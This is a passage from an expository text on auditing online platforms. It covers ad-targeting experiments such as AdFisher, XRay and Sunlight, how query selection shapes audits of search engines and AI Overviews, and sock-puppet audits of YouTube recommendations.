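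AdFisher also chooses what to measure. It uses 90% of the data to train a classifier, a program that learns to guess which group a browser was in from the ads it received. It then tests the classifier on the remaining 10%. If the groups received the same kinds of ads, the classifier should be right about half the time. Because the test data isn't used in training, a pattern that appears in the training data by chance is unlikely to improve the classifier's guesses on the test data.

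Most of the experiments concerned Google's Ad Settings page, which let users see and edit the interests and demographic details that Google had inferred about them. In May 2014, Datta and colleagues sent 500 browsers to the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while another 500 waited. All 1,000 then collected ads from the *Times of India*. The classifier used these ads to identify each browser's group and was correct 81% of the time, with a p-value below 0.00005 after correction for the number of experiments. About 16% of the ads shown to the first group were for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, and the second group saw none of them. The Ad Settings page listed no interests for any browser in either group.

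Three variations run in July, including one that collected ads from the *Guardian* instead, also found significant differences. Google was therefore showing ads that depended on browsing history while its page for explaining such ads stayed blank.

The input that triggered the ads is less clear. The treated browsers visited 100 sites, including Watershed's own. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which a company pays to advertise to people who have already visited its site. If so, that one visit may have produced the ads without Google inferring anything about addiction. Removing Watershed's site from the list would have tested this. Comparison with the idle control group couldn't, because that group visited none of the 100 sites.

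Changing the settings did have some effect. In one experiment, all the browsers visited a dating site, and half then deleted the resulting interest in dating from Ad Settings. An ad headed "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times in the group that kept the interest and 78 times in the group that deleted it.

### Job ads for men and women

In the best-known experiment, Datta and colleagues set the gender in Ad Settings to female on 500 browsers and to male on another 500. All the browsers visited the 100 most popular employment websites and then collected ads. Two ads for a coaching service, which promised executive jobs at more than $200,000 a year, appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. The more common of the two reached 402 browsers in the male group and 60 in the female group.

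The team ran five versions of the experiment, each with 1,000 browsers:

| Month in 2014 | Sites visited first | Ads collected from | Classifier accuracy | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Employment | *Times of India* | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May | None | *Times of India* | 48% | 0.77 |
| July | Employment | *Times of India* | 55% | 0.20 |
| July | Employment | *Guardian* | 57% | 0.12 |
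| July | Employment and ten popular US sites | *Times of India* | 56% | 0.14 |

Only the first experiment found a significant difference, and its p-value is so low that chance is not a plausible explanation, even after correcting for five attempts. The two May experiments suggest an interaction effect, since gender made a difference only for browsers that had visited employment sites.

The July failures show how much the finding depended on one advertiser. When the team repeated the original setup, the two coaching ads appeared 48 times in total, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few for a significant result. The May experiment is strong evidence that gender changed the job ads on that site that month, but it is weak evidence about Google's job ads in general, and Datta and colleagues did not claim otherwise.

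### Why nobody could assign the blame

Random assignment established that the gender setting caused the difference, but it couldn't show who had acted on the setting, because the experiment treated Google, the advertisers and the websites as one black box.

Datta and colleagues described several possibilities. If the coaching service asked Google to favour men and Google allowed it, they would blame both companies. If the service instead targeted something correlated with being male, and so bypassed any safeguards Google had, they would blame the service. If Google's own software directed the ads to men, perhaps because it had learned that men clicked on them more often, they would blame Google.

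The auction could also send an ad mostly to men when no advertiser wants to reach men in particular. Advertisers compete for each space on a page. If companies whose ads have nothing to do with jobs pay more to reach women, a coaching service that bids the same amount for everyone will lose more of the auctions to reach women, and its ads will go mostly to men.

All of these explanations would produce the same counts, 1,852 and 318. Testing more browsers would make the counts more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the explanations differ only in messages between Google and its advertisers. An auditor who bought ads could control one advertiser's instructions, but not the competing bids or Google's software. Datta and colleagues doubted that outsiders could settle the matter, but pointed out that Google and the advertiser each had enough information to audit the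 other.

They still called the result discrimination and argued that its effect on women did not depend on anyone's intention. That seems right about the harm, but to stop it, a regulator has to know whose behaviour to change.

### XRay: many inputs, few accounts

AdFisher tests one input at a time. A Gmail inbox may hold hundreds of emails, any of which might trigger an ad, and testing each email separately would require thousands of accounts. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) showed how to test many inputs at once by giving each account a different subset of them.

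Suppose an auditor has six emails and three accounts, and places the emails like this:

| Email about | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | Yes | No | No |
| Pianos | No | Yes | No |
| Divorce | No | No | Yes |
| Taxes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cats | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debt | No | Yes | Yes |

If an ad appears only in account 3, the divorce email must have triggered it. If it appears in accounts 2 and 3, the debt email did. An ad that appears in all three matches no email, so the auditor calls it untargeted. Each extra account doubles the number of possible patterns. With m accounts the auditor can tell apart 2ᵐ − 2 emails, so ten accounts are enough for 1,022.

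This simple version works only if an ad appears in every account that contains its trigger and in no others. Real ads appear less consistently, so XRay places each email in randomly chosen accounts and looks for emails that are unusually common among the accounts that saw the ad.

The number of accounts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of emails. If each email has an even chance of being in any account, an email unrelated to an ad will be in all m accounts that saw the ad with probability 1/2ᵐ. Among N emails, about N/2ᵐ will be in all m accounts by coincidence. For 1,000 emails, 20 accounts that saw the ad bring this down to about 0.001. For a million emails, 30 accounts do the same.

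Lécuyer and colleagues proved this under several assumptions:

- A single email triggers the ad, or a small combination of emails does. The number of accounts needed rises steeply with the size of the combination.
- Accounts that contain the trigger are more likely to see the ad than accounts that don't, and these probabilities are the same for all emails and ads and do not change over time.
- Adding an email to an account never makes it ineligible for an ad.
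- Ads appear independently of one another.
- Every input that the auditor does not track is either the same in all accounts or independent of where the emails are.

They acknowledged that the independence assumption can fail. When an advertiser's daily budget runs out, its ad disappears even from accounts that contain the trigger.

### When the trigger is not among the emails

The last assumption concerns undisclosed inputs. Suppose the auditor opened account 1 on a laptop and accounts 2 and 3 on a phone, and an advertiser is paying to reach phone users. The ad appears in accounts 2 and 3 because of the phone, but the auditor attributes it to the debt email.

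With only three accounts, a mistake of this kind is unavoidable. An input can be in all of the accounts, in none, or in one of six other combinations, and the emails cover all six. Any hidden input that differs between the accounts and triggers an ad by itself will therefore be in exactly the same accounts as one of the emails.

Using more accounts makes a false match less likely. Twenty accounts allow more than a million patterns, and six emails use only six of them. If the auditor places the emails at random, the phone's pattern is very unlikely to match that of any email. XRay then reports the ad as untargeted, which is also wrong but less harmful than attributing the ad to the debt email. It also reports the ad as untargeted when every account shares the hidden input and is shown the ad. Lécuyer and colleagues acknowledge that an ad they call untargeted may depend on inputs they did not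 track, so the label means only that none of the emails in the experiment explains the ad.

Emails on similar subjects cause a related problem. If several emails about a Caribbean holiday each attract the same ad, it may appear in accounts that have no email in common. In tests on Amazon, XRay's recall (the share of real triggers that it found) fell from 97% to 30% when products overlapped in this way. Lécuyer and colleagues raised recall back to 93% by first grouping items that attracted similar recommendations, then keeping each group together when assigning items to accounts.

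### Checking the answers on Amazon and YouTube

XRay's developers tested its accuracy on Amazon and YouTube because both told users why they were seeing a recommendation. Amazon might explain, for example, that it was suggesting a colouring book because the customer's wish list included crayons. The researchers put different products on the wish lists of different Amazon accounts, played different videos on different YouTube accounts, and compared XRay's answers with the companies' explanations. With 20 products or videos, XRay achieved over 90% recall and over 90% precision (the share of its answers that were correct), using 8 accounts on Amazon and 12 on YouTube.

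This check assumes that the companies' explanations were complete. If Amazon had also used a customer's postcode without disclosing it, the postcode would have appeared in neither XRay's results nor Amazon's explanation, and the two would still have matched.

A smaller test on Gmail avoided this weakness. The researchers bought four ads themselves and targeted them at the keywords "Chaldean poetry", "steampunk", "cosplay" and "falconry". XRay matched all four to the right emails. The Gmail results also supported the prediction about how many accounts would be needed. As the number of emails increased from 2 to 51, the number of accounts needed for good accuracy rose only from 8 to 21.

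### Sunlight

XRay's average accuracy was high, but it gave no measure of confidence in any single answer. This matters when an investigator wants to act on one suspicious ad out of thousands. The Columbia group addressed this problem in a successor, *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015).

Sunlight splits the accounts into two sets. It uses the first to form a hypothesis about which inputs triggered each ad, and the second to test it. The test is simple because the auditor knows the probability that each email was placed in an account. If that probability was 20%, and an ad appeared in ten accounts in the second set, the probability that all ten contained a given unrelated email is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

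Sunlight then corrects for the number of guesses. In the largest Gmail experiment, the researchers placed more than 300 emails in 119 accounts and collected 19,543 different ads. Testing that many ads at the 5% level could produce nearly a thousand false positives even if none were targeted. After the correction, Sunlight classified 2,890 ads as targeted.

On XRay's own data from Amazon and YouTube, the stricter method made no false accusations but missed more of the real triggers:

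| | XRay | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, Amazon | 81% | 100% |
| Precision, YouTube | 93% | 100% |
| Recall, Amazon | 78% | 46% |
| Recall, YouTube | 68% | 52% |

Targeting is hardest to detect in rare ads. If only three accounts in the second set see an ad, the p-value at 20% odds can't fall below 0.2³, or 0.008, which is seldom significant after correction in a large experiment. An investigator looking for a few illegal ads may therefore miss them, however blatant the targeting.

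Sunlight can also link an ad to an irrelevant email along with the one that triggers it. If its hypothesis is that either of two emails triggers an ad, but only one does, the probability in the ten-account example rises to about 0.00004, which is still low enough to pass. The researchers couldn't explain some results. For instance, a luggage company's ad matched an email about ordering cheap drugs online. The ad appeared 437 times, almost always beside that email, so they thought some targeting was probably taking place.

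The method still assumes that accounts are independent, although the car experiment had given reason to doubt this. Lecuyer and colleagues knew of permutation tests but assumed independence because it made the calculations faster and weak effects easier to detect. They advised investigators to check important findings by other means.

Those findings included ads that matched emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation and debt. Google stated on a Gmail help page at the time that it did not target ads based on such subjects. As with the job ads, the researchers could not tell whether Google or an advertiser had chosen the targeting, or whether an algorithm had produced it without anyone choosing it. They could not continue the experiment past 33 days because Google shut down these Gmail ads in November 2014.

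The experiments also could not show how often real people saw such ads. *Beyond content analysis* (2019) proposed detecting targeted ads with real users while they browsed.

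## Political and health searches: how researchers choose queries

Random assignment can show that an input changes what a platform returns, but not how many people supply that input. On a search engine the most important input is usually the query, so the auditor's choice of queries determines which question the audit can answer. An auditor can find out how Google treats the query "flat earth" by submitting it, but finding out what people see on Google requires the queries they type, in about the proportions in which they type them. Google has this data and outsiders mostly don't, so researchers build their query sets from substitutes.

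### Where queries come from

The easiest substitute is the researchers' own judgement. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, chose six queries by discussion among themselves. Three name conspiracy theories ("flat earth", "new world order", "qanon") and three name subjects that attract such theories ("9/11", "illuminati", "george soros"). Such a set over-represents famous topics on which researchers already expect problems and misses phrases they have never heard of. Experts can also misjudge the phrases they know. The team expected the names of theories to return more conspiracy content than the general subjects, but "illuminati" returned more of it than "new world order", which is also a term in international relations.

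Researchers have less discretion when they take queries from a published list. Most of the 120 queries in the 2012 Google audit came from such a list. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, took 55,393 queries from Google's page of trending searches over 40 days. Trending lists favour searches that have just become popular and leave out those that people make steadily in small numbers, which probably include most searches about symptoms.

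In *Bias or Balance?*, Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026) instead wrote one query for each of the 38 statements on political issues that Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties, listed for the 2024 European election. Many people search for more information after using such sites, so the subjects are realistic, but the researchers chose the wording themselves. They also checked that each query's results matched its statement, which keeps the set on topic but could exclude wordings that the engine handles badly.

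Autocomplete, the list of suggestions that appears as someone types, gives researchers wording that other people have used. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, began with 21 queries of their own, such as "Donald Trump" and "Russia", and added four Google suggestions for each. "2017 US President" produced the same four suggestions for all 187 participants, while "China" produced 69 different ones across the group. Of the 15,337 searches in the study, 11,713 were suggestions, so Google supplied about three-quarters of the searches used to audit it. Google also withholds suggestions it considers harmful, so an auditor who relied on autocomplete to look for misinformation would miss many of the most relevant searches.

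Researchers can also ask people what they would type. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020), in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, surveyed 392 American voters before the 2018 midterm elections and collected 2,526 phrases, 84% of which appeared only once. Surveys produce wording that no researcher would think of, but they over-represent searches that come to mind easily and that people are willing to share. They also don't capture how people change their searches after seeing the results.

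The most realistic source of queries is the browsing records of people who agree to share them, which show what they typed and how often. But people who will install monitoring software may differ from those who refuse, and they may save embarrassing searches for another device. Phone searches are often missing too, because browser extensions mostly record desktop use.

### What voters search for

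Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine compared their voters' phrases with a query set from an earlier audit. For that audit, *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (2019), Hu, Jiang and colleagues took partisan phrases from politicians' speeches and added Google's suggestions. They found that snippets, the short extracts under each link, were generally more partisan than the pages they came from.

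Only seven of the 495 phrases from the speeches exactly matched a phrase in the voters' list. Two groups of voters might not match each other much better, because so many phrases occurred only once. The seven phrases' share of the voters' entries is a more useful figure. They included "early voting" and "gun control", and made up 36 of the 2,526 entries, or 1.4%. The finding about snippets may well be true of partisan queries in general, but the speeches give little idea of how often voters make such queries.

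Using candidates' names as queries raises a similar problem. One audit of the 2018 election did this and found no evidence of bias for or against either party, Stanford News reported. But only 391 of the phrases that Mustafaraj and colleagues collected mentioned a candidate, and half of those included other words, as in "Bredeson stance on healthcare". Other voters wanted to know where to vote, what a ballot measure would do or who was ahead in the polls.

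The researchers also classed 31% of the voters' phrases as biased, using a broad definition that covered any hint of preference, such as "will Beto win" or "blue wave". About 69% of the voters supplied at least one biased phrase, so an audit that uses only neutral queries leaves out a common kind of search.

Whether this matters depends on how the engine responds. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, asked liberals and conservatives in California, Ohio and Texas for five queries about a Senate candidate. They ran all 1,878 distinct queries from a browser with no history on the day before the election. To compare the two groups they used the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set:

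overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 distinct queries and liberals 170. The two groups had 29 in common, so the overlap was 29/170, or 0.17, which was also the average for all the candidates. The websites in the search results overlapped more, with an average of 0.45, and that overlap fell by only 16% when the researchers removed every query that both groups had used.

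The survey design probably contributed to this. The question gave each respondent a candidate's name, and the most common type of answer was little more than that name. Queries that share a name are likely to return some of the same results. An overlap of 0.17 is also hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two random halves of the liberals, which would serve as a noise floor.

*It matters how you google it?* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an experiment with simulated users searching about immigration and climate change. The choice of query led to substantially different sources, while search history did not. The experiment drew on research linking people's politics to their search terms. Van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues (2022) did a study of this kind, *Searching differently?*, with 1,994 people in the Netherlands. The two results are compatible if a candidate's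 name makes the results of different searches more alike and an issue such as immigration has no term with the same effect. Neither study tested that explanation.

### Partisan sources on Google, 2018 and 2023

Two studies by overlapping teams show the effect of the query set most clearly. In the first, *Auditing partisan audience bias within Google search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration. A browser extension ran searches on each person's computer, with their logins and history in place. The team scored websites by who shared them on Twitter, from −1 for sites that only Democrats shared to +1 for sites that only Republicans shared. They found little evidence of a filter bubble. The partisan lean of the results varied with the query and the position on the page.

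The extension searched in a normal window and a private one at the same moment but, like DuckDuckGo's test, made no duplicate search to measure the noise. Because the researchers fixed the starting queries for everyone, the study could show whether Google gave Democrats and Republicans different results for the same query, but not whether the two groups searched for different things.

In the later study, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022, a preprint of work published in 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues saved the results pages that volunteers saw during their own everyday searches. They collected 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. They also recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited, whether through Google or not. The table gives the gap in average score between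 strong Republicans and strong Democrats, on the same scale from −1 to +1.

| News sources | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Unreliable news sites appeared on 2.05% of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020. A page counted if even one of its links led to an unreliable site, so the share of links that led to such sites was smaller.

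Robertson and colleagues concluded that people's own choices, more than Google's algorithm, led them to partisan and unreliable news. The gap in what Google showed the two parties' supporters was small in both years, and measuring it did not require guessing what people type. This is good evidence that Google was not giving the two groups very different sources, at least on desktop computers and on average.

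The evidence that queries explain most of the small partisan gap is weaker. In 2020, for example, strong Republicans saw slightly different sources from independents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for the text of their queries. The queries were not randomly assigned, so people's locations, histories and interests may confound the result. Google's suggestions also influence what people type, and this analysis would count that influence as the user's choice.

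### Famous conspiracy theories and obscure ones

The six-query conspiracy audit used automated browsers in Ohio, California and London to search five engines in March and May 2021. Coders read all 375 distinct pages that appeared on the first page of results. Google returned almost nothing that promoted a conspiracy theory, apart from a small share of results for "new world order" at the two American locations in May. On Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, between a quarter and a half of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted one. The Russian engine Yandex returned the most results promoting conspiracy theories.

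The comparison of engines is convincing because every engine received the same queries at about the same time, and the pattern held in all three places and both months. But Urman and colleagues also wrote that Google had reduced the problem to "a few isolated instances", which is a much broader claim than six famous queries can support.

Famous phrases may be poor queries for studying data voids. A "data void" is a query on which little reliable material exists, so that whoever has written about it dominates the results. One example is "black on white crime", a phrase that white supremacist groups promoted and that Dylann Roof searched for before he murdered nine Black people in a church in Charleston. According to Mustafaraj and colleagues, reputable websites filled this void after the murders made the phrase notorious. By the time a phrase is well known enough for a researcher to think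 of it, others may already have published better material on it.

In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for data voids using 1.4 million queries from social media links that open a search with the words already filled in. They scored each results page from 0 to 1 by averaging the quality scores of its websites, and counted pages scoring 0.5 or less as low-quality. By this measure, 0.83% of the queries returned low-quality pages in October 2023 and 0.63% did in September 2024. One such query was "vril lizards droning process", which refers to a theory about parasitic lizards.

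This source has its own bias, because it consists of searches that somebody wanted other people to make. Some of the queries even specify which website the results must come from. "Covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com" limits the results to a single site with a quality score of 0. The poor results show that Google applies the restriction, and an auditor has to decide whether to count them against Google.

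Google used to place a warning above some low-quality results. In October 2023 the warning appeared for 0.021% of the queries, and by September 2024 it had disappeared, although many of the queries that used to trigger it still returned poor sources. This finding doesn't require a representative sample because it concerns how Google treated the same queries at different times.

### Counting queries or counting searches

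Suppose an auditor submits four queries about the measles vaccine and checks ten results for each. The numbers below are invented.

| Query | Searches per month | Unreliable results out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| measles vaccine | 90,000 | 0 |
| measles vaccine side effects | 9,000 | 1 |
| measles vaccine cover-up | 900 | 6 |
| measles vaccine doctors silenced | 100 | 9 |

If every query counts equally, 16 of the 40 results are unreliable, or 40%, and the engine looks dangerous. If each query counts in proportion to how often people search for it, the share is

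Σ w × b = (0.9 × 0) + (0.09 × 0.1) + (0.009 × 0.6) + (0.001 × 0.9) = 0.0153

where w is a query's share of all searches and b is the unreliable share of its results. Only 1.5% of the results that people receive are unreliable, and the engine looks sound.

Both figures are correct. The 40% describes how the engine treats these four queries, which would matter to an engineer trying to fix it, while the 1.5% describes what people who make these searches receive. But the 1.5% is an average, and it can hide serious harm to a few people. A thousand searches a month return mostly unreliable results, and the people who make them may be the ones most likely to refuse the vaccine.

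The weighted figure is also wrong if the list is incomplete. Suppose there are 500 rare phrases like the last one, each with 100 searches a month and nine bad results, and the auditor found only one of them. The true share of unreliable results would be 31% rather than 1.5%. This is a realistic danger because so many of the phrases in the voter survey occurred only once. Popular-search lists are almost useless for detecting missing rare phrases, because they exclude them by definition.

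The weighting problem affects Robertson and colleagues' estimate of how many data voids people meet. A model trained to recognise pages that deserved a warning gave an average rate of 0.77%, which they multiplied by five billion searches a day to get 38.5 million. This figure is best read as an illustration, because it assumes that a query from a social media link is as likely to return poor results as an ordinary search. The researchers acknowledged that their queries did not represent those of real users, but suggested that the true rate might be higher, since only 0.1% of the queries contained a conspiracy-related keyword. It could equally be much lower, because most everyday searches are for things like shops and football scores.

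### Wording, language and place

Researchers can test whether small changes in a query's wording change the answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. For some of them, the researchers wrote neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" A parent could type any of the three, and the right answer is the same. If the answers differ by more than random variation, the wording caused the difference.

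Other audits word their queries differently for different aims. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, studied abortion videos on YouTube. They had three simulated users search only for "abortion" to see which side of the debate YouTube favoured. They gave three others 17 mostly loaded queries, such as "abortion causes cancer" and "abortion herbs are safer", to see whether YouTube had removed misinformation, as it had promised. Loaded queries are a fair way to check whether false videos are still available, but not to estimate how many viewers find them.

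The subject of a query can also change how much personalisation an auditor detects. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) tested DuckDuckGo, Google and Yahoo and found that results about the Israel–Palestine conflict varied more with a user's location and browsing than results for unrelated queries did. The 2012 audit found no effect of browsing history on Google. Google may have changed between the two studies, and their methods differ, but the contrast is also a reason not to assume that a null result for one set of queries applies to another.

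Location made little difference in the conspiracy audit, but all three locations were English-speaking. *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), a review of 128 audits, found that the field focuses disproportionately on English and on Western countries, especially the United States. The review points out that the same algorithm will return different results in another language because it has different pages to choose from. A query with many good answers in English may be a data void in a smaller language. Translating English queries might not reveal this, since people in another country may ask different questions.

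Some queries don't name a place, so the search engine has to infer one. Voters in the 2018 survey wrote phrases such as "voting near me". Mustafaraj and colleagues later submitted 40 of the survey's queries from Virginia and Massachusetts at the same moment, on the day of a primary election in Virginia. Google appeared to respond to the election, but the researchers couldn't predict when it would. Results for a query like "voting" depend on where Google estimates the user is, so an auditor who searches from a data centre is testing results for a different estimated location from the voter's.

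### AI-written answers

Google's AI Overviews make the choice of queries matter even more, because the query also determines whether an overview appears. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their trending queries in March and April 2026. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found much higher rates for most of its query sets.

| Query set | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Trending searches | 13.7% |
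| Shopping queries from Amazon | 17.4% |
| Real users' searches (the ORCAS collection) | 51.5% |
| "Explain like I'm five" questions | 94.6% |

Much of this difference comes from how the queries were phrased. In the trending set, overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. These figures imply that only about 8% of the trending queries were questions. If half had been, overviews would have appeared for 37% of the set at the same two rates. Overviews were also more common for longer queries. The 51.5% figure is probably the best single estimate of how often users see overviews, but the trending set is better suited to studying how Google handles breaking news.

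Xu and colleagues found fewer AI Overviews on politically sensitive subjects. Google says it holds them back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but doesn't publish the criteria. Phrasing changes the rate at which overviews appear almost sevenfold, so an auditor has to compare political questions with similarly phrased questions on other subjects to estimate the effect of the subject alone.

The baby-care audit found that the code of a results page sometimes contained an overview that Google did not display, so a script that reads only the code would sometimes record an answer that no user saw.

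The choice of queries may also affect findings about the credibility of sources. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, whereas an earlier audit by Aral and colleagues had found them less credible. The earlier audit used a fixed list of queries, while the new one used trending searches. The new audit also took place later and scored websites on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into broad classes. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Running both query sets in the same week and scoring the results both ways would show which one does.

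Studies that compare AI systems often drop some queries after running them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* compared sources only for the 7,439 queries on which Google's ordinary search, its overviews and its chatbot Gemini all returned sources. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise kept only the queries that every engine answered. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to queries that the AI systems answer, so a system that refused every difficult medical question would not be penalized.

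Answers also vary from run to run. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the wording of the answers stayed similar. Results were less stable for small communities than for large ones. If a system cites a particular unreliable site in 30% of its answers to a question, an auditor who asks once has a 70% chance of missing it, which falls to about 3% (0.7¹⁰) if the auditor asks ten times.

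The audit recommends repeating every query. How many repeats are worthwhile depends on the question. Suppose an auditor samples n queries, runs each one m times, and reports the average share of answers with an error. The variance of that average is

B/n + W/(n × m)

where B measures how much the error rate differs between queries and W how much the answers to one query differ between runs. If B is 0.04 and W is 0.16, a thousand queries run once give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A hundred queries run ten times cost the same and give 2.4 points. For an overall average, new queries are worth more than repeats. To say anything about a single query, or about the difference between "safe" and "unsafe", the auditor needs the repeats.

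Chatbots make queries even harder to choose. In June 2026 about four in ten American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). People tend to write longer requests to a chatbot than to a search engine, often with details about themselves, so few prompts occur twice and auditors can't weight them by the popularity of an exact phrase. Auditors can instead estimate how often people ask about a subject and sample many wordings within it, but this requires real conversations, which are more private than search records.

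Many chatbots can also draw on a user's past conversations. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser for every search, and the baby-care audit searched without logging in, so both measured the results Google gives without a user's history. Someone who told a chatbot last month that she was pregnant may get a different answer to "is ibuprofen safe?" from someone who didn't. To measure this, an auditor could create a group of new accounts, then have a conversation about pregnancy on a random half of them and an unrelated conversation of the same length on the rest. The auditor would then ask about ibuprofen several times from each account, using a separate chat each time and first deleting any memory of the previous ibuprofen questions.

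## YouTube: accounts trained to watch, compared with real viewers

An auditor of a search engine chooses the queries, but YouTube recommends videos without a query, based partly on what the account has watched. To study these recommendations, an auditor has to give a test account a viewing history, usually by having a program play videos.

### How to build a viewer

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand describe the usual procedure in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024). The auditor first trains a sock puppet by having it watch a set of videos. The puppet then opens one more video, the seed, and records the recommendations that appear beside it. It opens one of these, records the new list, and repeats these two steps.

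The auditor has to decide which training videos to use, how many, and in what order. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, took its training videos from the top results for popular searches. Each puppet watched ten of them in random order, spending about five minutes on each. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022) used 40 training videos and played up to half an hour of each. In its trial runs, the recommendations sometimes changed after 20 videos and sometimes only after 30 or more.

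The puppet also needs a rule for picking the next video. It can always take the first recommendation, pick one at random, or copy what a real person watched. YouTube offers at least 40 recommendations beside each video, and a puppet can't go back to try a different one. Chandio and colleagues therefore followed only five paths from each seed, using a separate, identically trained puppet for each path.

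The auditor also decides where and when to record recommendations. The homepage shows them before the viewer has chosen anything, and the sidebar shows them next to the video playing. Autoplay starts the top sidebar video, labeled "up next", if the viewer does nothing.

### Rabbit holes and filter bubbles

Critics say YouTube creates filter bubbles by recommending more of what a viewer already watches. They also say its recommendations grow steadily more extreme, so that someone who starts with mild political videos ends up with extremist ones, a pattern often called a rabbit hole. An audit can find the first effect without finding the second.

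Some audits crawl YouTube without an account or a viewing history. A program collects the recommendations attached to a video or channel, follows them to other videos or channels, and maps the links. This was easy when YouTube's API, its official interface for outside programs, supplied the data, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the API no longer does.

Studies that mapped YouTube's recommendations produced different findings. According to Srba and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) found paths of recommendations from large media channels to extreme content. According to Chandio and colleagues, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that YouTube favoured popular videos over niche ones. These findings can both be true, because a path to extreme content can exist even if most recommendations lead elsewhere. Mapping the links between videos doesn't measure how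 many people follow them.

Researchers still use this approach. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes an audit of YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Browsers without cookies opened the section and then followed four videos through autoplay. This is a sensible way to study what YouTube offers a viewer with no watch history, but it can't show what a regular viewer gets.

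In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) had each puppet watch videos of one political ideology. They then recorded its homepage and followed a series of up-next videos from a seed video. Chandio and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that both the homepage and the up-next videos push users towards increasingly biased and radical political content. If so, the study found a rabbit hole as well as a filter bubble, at least for a viewer who accepts each up-next video.

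### Into a misinformation bubble and out again

Tomlein and colleagues (2021) tested whether an account could leave a filter bubble as well as enter one. In March 2021 they ran 50 puppets, ten for each of five conspiracy theories. Every puppet watched 40 videos that promoted its theory and then 40 that debunked it. All the puppets had the same date of birth and connected from the same place in Virginia. Srba and colleagues published the extended version of the study.

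The researchers labelled 2,914 videos by hand. They scored each list of recommendations by counting a promoting video as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a debunking one as −1, and taking the average. The table shows the scores for the top ten videos in the sidebar.

| Conspiracy theory | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
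| Flat Earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching videos that promoted a theory made the sidebar recommendations significantly worse for only two of the theories, 9/11 and vaccines. For 9/11, promoting videos rose from 14% of recommendations to 43%, then fell back to 13%. Search results didn't get worse for any theory. Watching debunking videos significantly improved the sidebar for every theory except the moon landing, and much of the improvement came right after the first video.

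Part of this quick escape may be due to where the researchers measured it. They compared the sidebar next to promoting videos with the sidebar next to debunking videos. If YouTube tends to recommend debunking videos next to other debunking videos, the score improves even if the account's history has no effect.

The homepage doesn't have this problem because no video is playing there. It also improved significantly for four of the five theories. The exception was 9/11. Videos promoting that theory made up 3% of the homepage at the start, 19% after the first phase and 15% at the end. These percentages are rough, because most of the homepage labels came from a classifier that missed about a third of promoting videos in testing. But they are some evidence that a bubble on the homepage can outlast one in the sidebar.

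### Real viewers and what they choose

Studies of real viewers attribute more of what people watch to their own choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes two that tracked people's browsing for many months. On average, people did not watch more radical content as time passed or as a session went on. How much of it they watched was closely related to how much similar material they read or watched elsewhere.

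Chen and colleagues (2023) combined a survey with a browser extension that recorded what participants did. They found that subscriptions and links from other websites helped lead resentful users to extremist channels, which can happen without YouTube first recommending the channel.

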